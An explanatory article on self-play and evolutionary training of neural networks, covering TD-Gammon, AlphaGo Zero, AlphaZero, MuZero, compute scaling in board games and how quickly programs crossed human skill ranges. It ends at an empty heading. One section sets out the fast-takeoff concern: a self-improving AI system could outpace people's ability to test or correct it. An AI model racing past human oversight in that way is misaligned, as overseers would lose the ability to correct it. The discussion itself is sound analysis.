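# Self-play and evolutionary training of neural networks, and the risk of rapid capability gains

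## What does it mean to train a neural network against copies of itself?

In self-play, an AI system trains with a copy or an earlier version of itself as its opponent, partner or task-setter. Researchers have used it since the 1950s, mostly on games. Zhang, Xu and colleagues credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Evolutionary training, a related family of methods, improves a system by selecting among many varied copies. Neither approach needs a person to demonstrate the task, which is why both come up in arguments about how fast AI could advance.

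### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a simple one that learned to play backgammon. Its nodes are arranged in layers, and each connection from one layer to the next has one of these numbers, called its weight. The first layer receives numbers that encode the board. Each node in the later layers multiplies its inputs by the weights of the incoming connections, adds up the results, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The last layer gives an estimate of how the game will end.

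A network's weights are the parameters that determine how it behaves. The same network can play like a master with one set of weights and randomly with another. Tesauro's best network in the first experiments had 40 nodes in its middle layer, whereas *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to a language model with 30 billion parameters.

Training means changing a network's weights until its outputs are good enough. Most training uses gradient descent, which works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the network's error, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times.

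In supervised learning, the training data include the right answer for every input, and the error is how far the network's output is from that answer. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned backgammon this way from a database of expert games. Language models get most of their initial training similarly, by predicting the next piece of text that people wrote.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with no right answers to copy. The system acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated world or a set of tasks, and receives a number, the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. The rule by which the system chooses its next action is its policy, and the goal is a policy that maximizes the expected value of

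r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a board game the reward usually arrives only at the end. A system that loses after sixty moves has to work out which of the sixty were at fault, and this problem of assigning credit held reinforcement learning back for decades.

### The three forms of self-play

Reinforcement learning on a game needs an opponent, and the learner improves little against a badly matched one. A beginner that always plays a champion loses whatever it does, so the reward doesn't indicate which moves were better. Self-play avoids this problem by using copies of the learner as opponents.

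In symmetric play against a current copy, one network chooses the moves for both sides. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the games get harder as the learner improves, without anyone planning it. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum. The method suits zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. However, Tesauro warned that a system could explore only a small part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that works only because its copy plays the same way.

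A network that plays against its past versions, or against a whole population of policies, meets a wider range of opponents. Zhang and colleagues use a single loop to describe self-play methods. A program keeps a store of policies. In each round it draws opponents from the store, trains a new policy against them and adds it to the store. It then measures how the stored policies perform against each other, and uses the scores to decide how often each is used as an opponent in the next round. Training many different agents together, so that each meets a range of opponents, is usually called population training.

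Many tasks have no two equal sides, however. As *It Takes Four to Tango* (2022) points out, ordinary self-play applies only to symmetric zero-sum games, which leaves out a robot learning to reach a given position. Asymmetric self-play covers such cases by having one copy set tasks for another. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, called the two copies Alice and Bob. Alice takes a series of actions in the environment and stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, in environments that can restart, repeat it. If Alice takes time A and Bob takes time B, then up to a scaling constant

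Bob's reward = −B

Alice's reward = B − A, or zero if that is negative

Suppose an episode allows 30 steps. If Alice spends 5 steps on a task and Bob needs 12, Alice earns 7. If Bob also needs 5, Alice earns nothing. If Bob fails, the formula counts all the remaining steps as his, so a 5-step task that he fails earns Alice 20, while a 10-step task earns 10. Alice therefore does best by finding the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do.

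Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried this on a corridor of 25 positions. Alice's tasks were easy at first, because her early moves were random, and became harder during training. When the researchers kept Alice random throughout, Bob made some early progress but was later held back because he never saw a long journey. Language-model researchers have since used the same division of labor, with a proposer that invents tasks and a solver that attempts them.

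### Evolutionary training

Evolutionary training makes varied copies of a network or program, scores them, and builds the next generation from the best. Gradient learning uses the error to calculate which way to move each weight. Evolution instead tries changes, often random ones, and keeps those that score well, so it can also work on things without a usable gradient, such as program code. Researchers can combine it with self-play by letting the copies play each other and using the results as scores.

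### Checkers and backgammon

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes an early program that learned by playing against itself. It had no neural network. It chose moves by tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies, and judged positions with a weighted sum of 16 measures from Samuel's list of 38, plus a fixed term for the balance of pieces. Samuel first had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success, and then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, on the assumption that Alpha had got stuck.

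After 28 games the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than the person who had programmed it.

Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which he built at IBM in the early 1990s, brought self-play to neural networks. One network chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. The first games were absurdly long, often hundreds or even thousands of moves, where human games last 50 or 60. To assign credit, TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, which compares each of the network's estimates with the next one instead of waiting for the final result. If the estimate of White's chances rises from one position to the next, the earlier estimate was probably too low, and the rule nudges the weights to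 raise it:

change in weights = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × the sum, over k from 1 to t, of λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Yₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, α sets the size of the step, and ∇Yₖ is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate at move k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a correction applies to earlier positions. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the next estimate, and over many games its influence spreads back toward the opening.

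The best network given only the raw board as input matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games, without seeing any expert moves. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features as inputs, and this stronger version played world-class players. So TD-Gammon at its best used some human knowledge, even though it learned to judge positions from its own games. In 1991 it lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

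TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For thirty years, experts had almost always played certain opening rolls with a risky move known as slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favored splitting the back checkers instead, and within a few years nearly all tournament players had switched.

Tesauro was cautious about whether the success would extend to other games. The dice had helped, because they forced the network into varied positions and ensured that even random play eventually finished a game. He expected chess and Go, which have no dice, to be harder. More than twenty years passed before AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind, mastered Go by starting from random play and using no human games.

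### Why forecasters pay attention

How well a network learns from examples depends on their number and quality. Liu and colleagues note that high-quality human text is finite, so a language model cannot keep improving indefinitely by training on more of it. Quality is the older problem. Tesauro observed that experts in backgammon and Othello had come to reject many beliefs they once held almost unanimously. A network that learns to imitate experts will also learn their mistakes.

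Self-play loosens both limits. A computer can simulate a board game far faster than people can play one, and it can produce what Tesauro called "a potentially unlimited amount of training experience". Developers can get more of this experience by buying more computing power, which is much easier than finding more grandmasters. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) states the same ambition for language models, a source of training data "limited by compute rather than human knowledge".

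Investors have backed reinforcement learning, the broader idea of learning from trial and error. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the startup of David Silver, a lead researcher on DeepMind's Go programs, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation to pursue superintelligence through this method.

The advantage depends on being able to simulate the task and score the result, and Tesauro already saw that this might not be possible outside games. A financial trading system, for instance, may have only a fixed stock of historical data to learn from. Liu and colleagues now see the supply of training environments as the main bottleneck for language models, and they cite reports that major laboratories have considered spending more than $1 billion a year to build them.

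### Self-play is not recursive self-improvement

Discussions of rapid progress often confuse self-play with recursive self-improvement. A self-play system gets better at a task by practicing it. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the methods used to build AI systems, so progress leads to further progress. TD-Gammon got better at backgammon through self-play, but no better at designing backgammon programs. Playing more games changed its weights but could not change the learning rule, network size or reward, which Tesauro chose.

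Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that terms such as "self-play", "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for very different ambitions. They separate bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Self-play in Go is bounded because the rules of the game always decide who won. Nearly all the papers in the survey describe bounded self-refinement.

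Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can modify their own learning algorithm, within a framework that keeps only the useful changes. His first attempt, in a 1987 thesis, applied a method for evolving programs to itself, to evolve better methods of evolving programs. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, likewise lists recursive self-improvement as a pathway from human-level general AI to superintelligence, separate from scaling up models and data.

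Some recent systems are harder to classify. In Liu and colleagues' SPADE system, a single language model writes its own training environments as computer programs and then learns to solve them, so the model takes over some of the work that Tesauro did by hand. People still wrote the learning rule and the formula that rewards a good environment, so SPADE is an ambitious form of self-play. An AI system that did AI research could also combine the two ideas by finding a better way to run self-play.

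### The argument for concern

AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players within days by learning from games against itself. If a more general AI system could generate its own experience in the same way, the supply of human knowledge would no longer limit its progress. It might then go from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within days to months, which is called a fast takeoff. That might leave people too little time to test it, correct it or prepare for it.

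## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero pass the best players within days?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by using tree search to find better moves than its neural network would choose alone, then training the network to choose those moves. Each round produced a slightly stronger player, whose games became the training data for the next round. DeepMind developed this design after building programs that first learned from human games.

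### AlphaGo learned from people first

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 for chess. No program can search every continuation. It has to ignore most moves and stop searching most lines of play before the game ends, so it needs good estimates of which moves are worth searching and who is ahead.

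AlphaGo Fan, the earliest version, had a separate network for each estimate. DeepMind trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The researchers then copied this network and improved the copy through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. They then trained a value network to predict the winner, using 30 million positions that each came from a different self-play game. When they had tried training it on human games, the network memorized how particular games ended, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result.

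To judge a position during play, AlphaGo Fan's search averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which a simpler policy very quickly played the game to the end. Human games were still useful at this stage, because the search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people pick varied promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

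AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its successor, AlphaGo Lee, had larger networks. It learned to judge positions by training on games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, hand-designed features or rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network with weights θ that outputs both move probabilities and a value. Its input is the arrangement of stones now and over the previous seven moves, plus the color of the player to move. The move probabilities, p, have one entry for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value, v, ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.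 The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and works its way down a tree of possible continuations. At each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + k × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and P(s, a) is the probability the network assigns to it. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The Q term favors moves that have led to good positions. The other term favors moves that the network rates highly, and it shrinks for each move as the search tries that move more often.

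When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree, stores p, and averages v into the Q of every move on the path that led there. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the result under the rules instead of v.

After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π:

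π(a) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / (the sum of N(s, b)^(1/τ) over all moves b)

For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so the program picks each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits. After that, τ is close to 0, and the program plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any move may be tried.

The same network plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game, the program stores π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to reduce

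loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second term, −π·log p, is the negative sum, over all moves, of π times the logarithm of p. It is smallest when p equals π. The last term is 0.0001 times the sum of the squared weights, and it discourages the extreme weights that come with memorizing examples.

AlphaGo Zero trains on positions from its most recent 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it in generating new games only if it wins more than 55% of them. Each round of self-play has 25,000 games, so the first run of 4.9 million games took about 196 rounds in three days. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that performance improved only slightly in each round. AlphaGo Zero improved fast because the rounds followed one another so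 quickly.

### One position worked through

Suppose a position has three sensible moves, and the search spreads its 1,600 visits over them like this, with τ at 1:

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Training target π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 1,100 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.10 | 100 | 0.06 |

The search tends to try A first because the network gives it twice the probability of B. It then shifts to B because the positions after B turn out better. After these visits, the exploration term in the selection formula is k × 0.6 × 40/401, or about 0.060k, for A, and k × 0.3 × 40/1,101, or about 0.011k, for B, where 40 is the square root of 1,600. The search will therefore choose B over A again only if B's average value is at least 0.049k higher.

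The loss term −π·log p is about 1.10 for this position and would fall to 0.78 if the network's probabilities matched the targets. The network produces a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss for each score is p − π, which gives 0.35 for A, −0.39 for B and 0.04 for C. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so A's score falls, B's rises and C's falls slightly. Subtracting these slopes from the scores once would change the probabilities to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, making B the network's first choice.

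Real training steps are much smaller, and they change weights that the network uses for every position. Adjusting the weights for one position also changes the network's probabilities in similar positions that have never come up, so 1,600 simulations on one board can improve play on others.

Training also adjusts the value estimate, v, using the same position. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers v. That adjustment may be wrong, since the position could have been good and the player could have lost because of a mistake forty moves later. But the network trains on millions of positions, and such errors tend to average out.

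### Why search can teach the network that guides it

The network can learn from a search that relies on the network's own estimates because the search adds computation. The network judges a position in a single pass, while the search applies the same network to as many as 1,600 later positions and combines the results. For example, a single pass may miss a capture that takes six moves to complete. Once the search has played out those moves, the captured stones are off the board and the position is much easier to judge. The search then uses that judgment to update its estimate of the move that started the sequence.

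Averaging over many positions also helps the search. A neural network makes occasional large errors, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that averaging tends to cancel these out. Traditional chess programs use alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and evaluates a move by the single position at the end of that line, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move.

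Training teaches the network to produce in one pass roughly what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better move probabilities and can spend its simulations on deeper or subtler lines of play. Researchers call this process policy iteration, because it alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. The method is much older than AlphaGo, but using a powerful search for both steps inside the training loop was new.

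Search alone would not be enough, because a network that overrates some kind of position also misleads the search. The game's result, z, corrects this because it comes from the rules of Go. If players who enter such positions lose more often than v predicts, training lowers v for those positions. However, this correction requires the opposing copy of the network to take advantage of the mistake, and people later beat strong Go programs by exploiting mistakes that self-play had not corrected.

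DeepMind also measured how much search contributes after training. With search, the final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without it, the same network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move, so searching during the game added 2,130 points. The network's rating from a single pass per move was still close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had beaten a professional.

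### The three-day and 40-day runs

The three-day run began with random moves. After 3 hours, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of influence, territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It also found standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. Ladders, long chases that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training.

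AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played the version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same time limits, and won 100 games to 0.

DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many layers for 40 days and 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

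| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and rollouts. In January 2017, Master beat top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master by 89 games to 11, about the score expected from a 327-point Elo lead.

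These numbers suggest that Go programs passed the best players without needing to discard human data. Master started from human games, yet it was already far beyond those players and stood 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Its better algorithm and network probably account for most of that gap. Silver and colleagues tested the network separately by training four designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, which is easier to train with many layers, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The 100–0 result therefore reflects a better network as well as a better way of learning.

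The three days also cover only the final run. DeepMind had tuned the search settings on a network from a preliminary run, and it tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. This work needed no human games, but it did need people, experiments and experience from building the earlier versions.

### A network trained on human games

To compare self-play with imitation more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server, most of them between amateurs. This network correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the three-day AlphaGo Zero and 51.3% for the 40-day version. With the same search added, the network trained on human games also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

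Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, because a network that imitates people also copies their mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's training targets came from a search for winning moves, and they improved as the program did, whereas the human games stayed the same.

The two networks also differed in how well they judged positions. According to the paper's data, AlphaGo Zero's error in predicting the results of professional games was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the network trained on human games, although a sentence in the main text gives the opposite ranking. If the data are right, AlphaGo Zero predicted these results more accurately even though it had never seen a professional game.

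Self-play beat pure imitation in this experiment, but the experiment did not test whether human games are a good starting point for self-play. The match against AlphaGo Master comes closer to testing that. However, Master also differed from AlphaGo Zero in its input features and its use of rollouts, so its defeat does not show whether starting from human games helped or hurt.

### AlphaZero

Less than two months after publishing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, as well as Go. The loop and the loss were unchanged, but Silver and colleagues removed several parts that suited only Go:

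- AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.
- A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples out of each position. AlphaZero does not, since pawns move in only one direction.
- AlphaZero has no 400-game test for new networks. It updates one network continually and always uses the latest weights to generate games.
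- The settings of the search stay the same for all three games, except for the amount of random noise, which depends on the typical number of legal moves.

AlphaZero also used 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The same algorithm therefore worked for all three games, but each network could play only one, and training on chess did not help with shogi.

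Computers had surpassed the best human chess players two decades earlier, so in chess and shogi AlphaZero was compared with other programs. It passed Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under 2 hours. In Go, it passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. DeepMind estimated these times from games played at one second per move. The full chess run lasted 9 hours and produced 44 million games, or about 1,360 per second, which was possible only because thousands of specialized chips played in parallel. The later journal paper gives the same times for chess and shogi, but it reports that AlphaZero took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee in a 13-day Go run, so the time for Go depended heavily on the particular run.

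### The disputed match against Stockfish

After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and used its network to focus on the most promising ones.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its ability to recognize critical moments and spend more time on them, which Tord Romstad, one of its developers, said his team had put a lot of work into. Stockfish was also a year-old version with only 1 gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analyzed, far too little for its 64 search threads. Others complained that it had no opening book, the library of prepared first moves that chess programs normally use. AlphaZero was undefeated in that match, but in 1,200 further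 games that began from common human openings, it won 290 and lost 24.

DeepMind ran a larger match for the version of the paper that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the hardware configuration of the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won by large margins against a newer development version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, and it still beat Stockfish when given a tenth of its opponent's thinking time.

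The critics were partly right, since AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish shrank in the rematch. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, or leads of roughly 100 and 50 Elo points. The rematch was fairer and probably gives the better estimate, although no match between the two could be entirely equal because they run on different kinds of chips. It still showed that a program that started from random moves had overtaken one that people had refined for years. Independent programmers later used the published method to build Leela Chess Zero, which reached roughly Stockfish's level before Stockfish pulled ahead again.

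AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognize when a game was over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules with a learned model in all three roles, in a program called MuZero. One part of its network turns the board into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move will change that list and what reward will follow, and a third produces p and v from the list. The list does not have to describe a real board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also set a record for the average score over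 57 Atari video games, where it had no opponent and so was not using self-play. But it still learned from real games, in which the actual rules determined which moves were legal and who had won.

MuZero also allowed a cleaner test of how search affects training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two networks of the same size for the same amount of time on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. One learned from the results of search, and the other used Q-learning, a standard method that learns from observed rewards without searching. The Q-learning network learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Using more simulations per move during training sped up learning, though even six were enough for rapid progress. During play, extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers think this is because the learned model is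 less accurate for Atari games. If so, search is most useful where a program can accurately predict the consequences of its actions.

### What people still supplied

AlphaGo Zero learned Go strategy from what DeepMind called a blank slate, but people wrote its learning algorithm, designed its search and chose its loss function. They took the network design from image recognition, where it had already worked well, and arranged its input as a grid to match the board. They also built in the symmetries of Go.

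People supplied the rules as well, in the form of a perfect simulator. The program could try any move any number of times, with very little computation, and get the exact resulting position. MuZero replaced the simulator inside the search with a learned model, but something still has to produce the millions of games the program learns from.

Finally, self-play training needed a clear winner for each game, which the usual rules of Go do not always provide. Under those rules, players normally agree on which areas belong to whom, and the score is not well defined if a game stops before the boundaries are settled. A program that moves at random often stops in such positions. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives every final position an exact score, and used Chinese rules only for matches.

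Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. Poker is not such a game because players hide their cards, and MuZero does not directly address games with hidden information either. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials, though these problems have no opponent and no rule for deciding a winner.

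## Was the jump in Go sudden once computing power is counted?

AlphaGo Zero took only days to become strong, but it used an enormous amount of computing power in that time. Researchers have measured self-play programs in smaller games and found that their strength rises smoothly with computing power. DeepMind's final version was perhaps ten years ahead of the trend set by earlier Go programs. People disagree about how much of that lead came from new ideas and how much came from DeepMind putting far more money and people into Go than anyone had before.

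### The computing behind three days

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. If a game lasts 200 moves, and each move takes 1,600 simulations, the total is

4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion simulations

At 0.4 seconds per move, playing these games one after another would have taken about 12 years. DeepMind finished in three days by running many games at once.

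AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its games. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or about 2.3 years on a single chip. The full nine-hour run came to just over five chip-years.

The 40-day run of AlphaGo Zero had about six times as many games as the three-day run and a network twice as deep, so it used roughly 12 times as much computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the longer run took about 3.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. That would put the three-day run at about 3 × 10²². These figures exclude the earlier versions of AlphaGo and the experiments used to design AlphaGo Zero.

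Training time therefore depends heavily on how many chips a developer can run at once. With a tenth of the chips, AlphaZero's four hours of training would have been closer to two days.

### How strength grows with computing power

Measuring how playing strength depends on computing power requires many training runs, which is too expensive in full-size Go. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex instead, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The board can be any size, so Jones could make the game harder without changing its rules. He trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had the snapshots play each other.

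Jones then plotted the best rating any network reached with a given amount of training compute, meaning the total arithmetic done in training. At first, extra compute made no difference, and the networks played at random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, until the networks reached perfect play. Larger boards had curves of the same shape, but each step up in board size required seven times as much compute for perfect play. A 9×9 board therefore needed about 340 times as much as a 6×6 board.

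Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They expressed it through a number γ for each player's strength, where a player's Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ. If C is training compute, then

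γ is proportional to C^α

expected score of player 1 against player 2 = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

The exponent α determines how much extra compute helps. Setting C₁ to twice C₂ in the second formula gives the last column below.

| Game | α | Elo gain from 10 times the compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

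Neumann and Gros do not know why extra compute helped so much more in Hex. The reason may be a difference between the games, or it may be that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros kept the number of layers fixed.

Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. He compares this to a lottery in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins this lottery two times in three. Training may be partly a search through possible strategies, with more compute allowing more attempts, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

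Playing strength rises with the logarithm of computing, so each equal gain takes more computing than the last. In Hex, the first 500 points might take one hour, the next 500 another nine hours, and the 500 after that another 90. A program that trains on a fixed set of chips will therefore seem to improve very fast at first and then slow down, even if nothing unusual happens during training.

Jones did not know in advance whether strength would jump at some point, perhaps because a network had discovered a key idea, but he found no jumps. However, an Elo rating averages over many skills, so a smooth curve could hide sudden progress in some of them. These games are also small enough for programs to play perfectly or almost perfectly, and Jones cautions that the smoothness might be specific to Hex. A similar pattern in two other games makes that less likely, but nobody has run a comparable set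 of experiments on full-size Go.

Where the pattern holds, developers can work out the best network size for a given compute budget in advance, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, the best size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.62. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used far smaller networks than this trend would suggest. If the trend extends to Go, DeepMind could have reached the same strength with less compute by training larger networks for fewer steps. That is a long extrapolation, though, because Neumann and Gros used a simpler type of network with at most 256 nodes per layer.

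### Trading training for search

A program can also use computing power during a game, by searching more positions before each move. Jones tested how training compute trades off against this search on the 9×9 board. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a network needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until it was hardly searching at all.

This surprised Jones, because searching during a game takes so much less computing power than training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position the network might meet. The program then benefits from that training in every later game.

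The tradeoff makes it harder to compare AlphaGo with earlier programs, because AlphaGo also had far more hardware during play. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) examines DeepMind's tests of the 2015 version on different machines. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best earlier programs. On the largest setup, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, the same algorithm's rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level.

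However, the hardware used during play cannot explain the next jump. AlphaGo Zero won every game against the version that beat Lee Sedol, even though it ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialized chips and the earlier version used 48.

### Crossing the human range took decades

Grace (2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. The estimate appears in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were probably better than beginners by 1987. Grace sets the end point at 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

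Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human rating, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A 1957 program played at roughly 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, and in 2006 Rybka reached 2,902, passing the highest rating any person had achieved. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall. Other AI Impacts summaries (2020) give over 30 years for English draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where programs had reached only a high professional level. Image classification went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

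The early figures are poorly supported. Go programs of the 1980s seldom played in human tournaments, so estimates of their strength are partly guesses. AI Impacts could not find the original source for the 1957 chess rating.

The totals also don't show how uneven the pace was. Go programs took about 25 years to go from beginner to strong amateur, the level of the best programs in 2012. They reached the top about four years later, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. An estimate of how much warning people had therefore depends heavily on which of these periods it uses.

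### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

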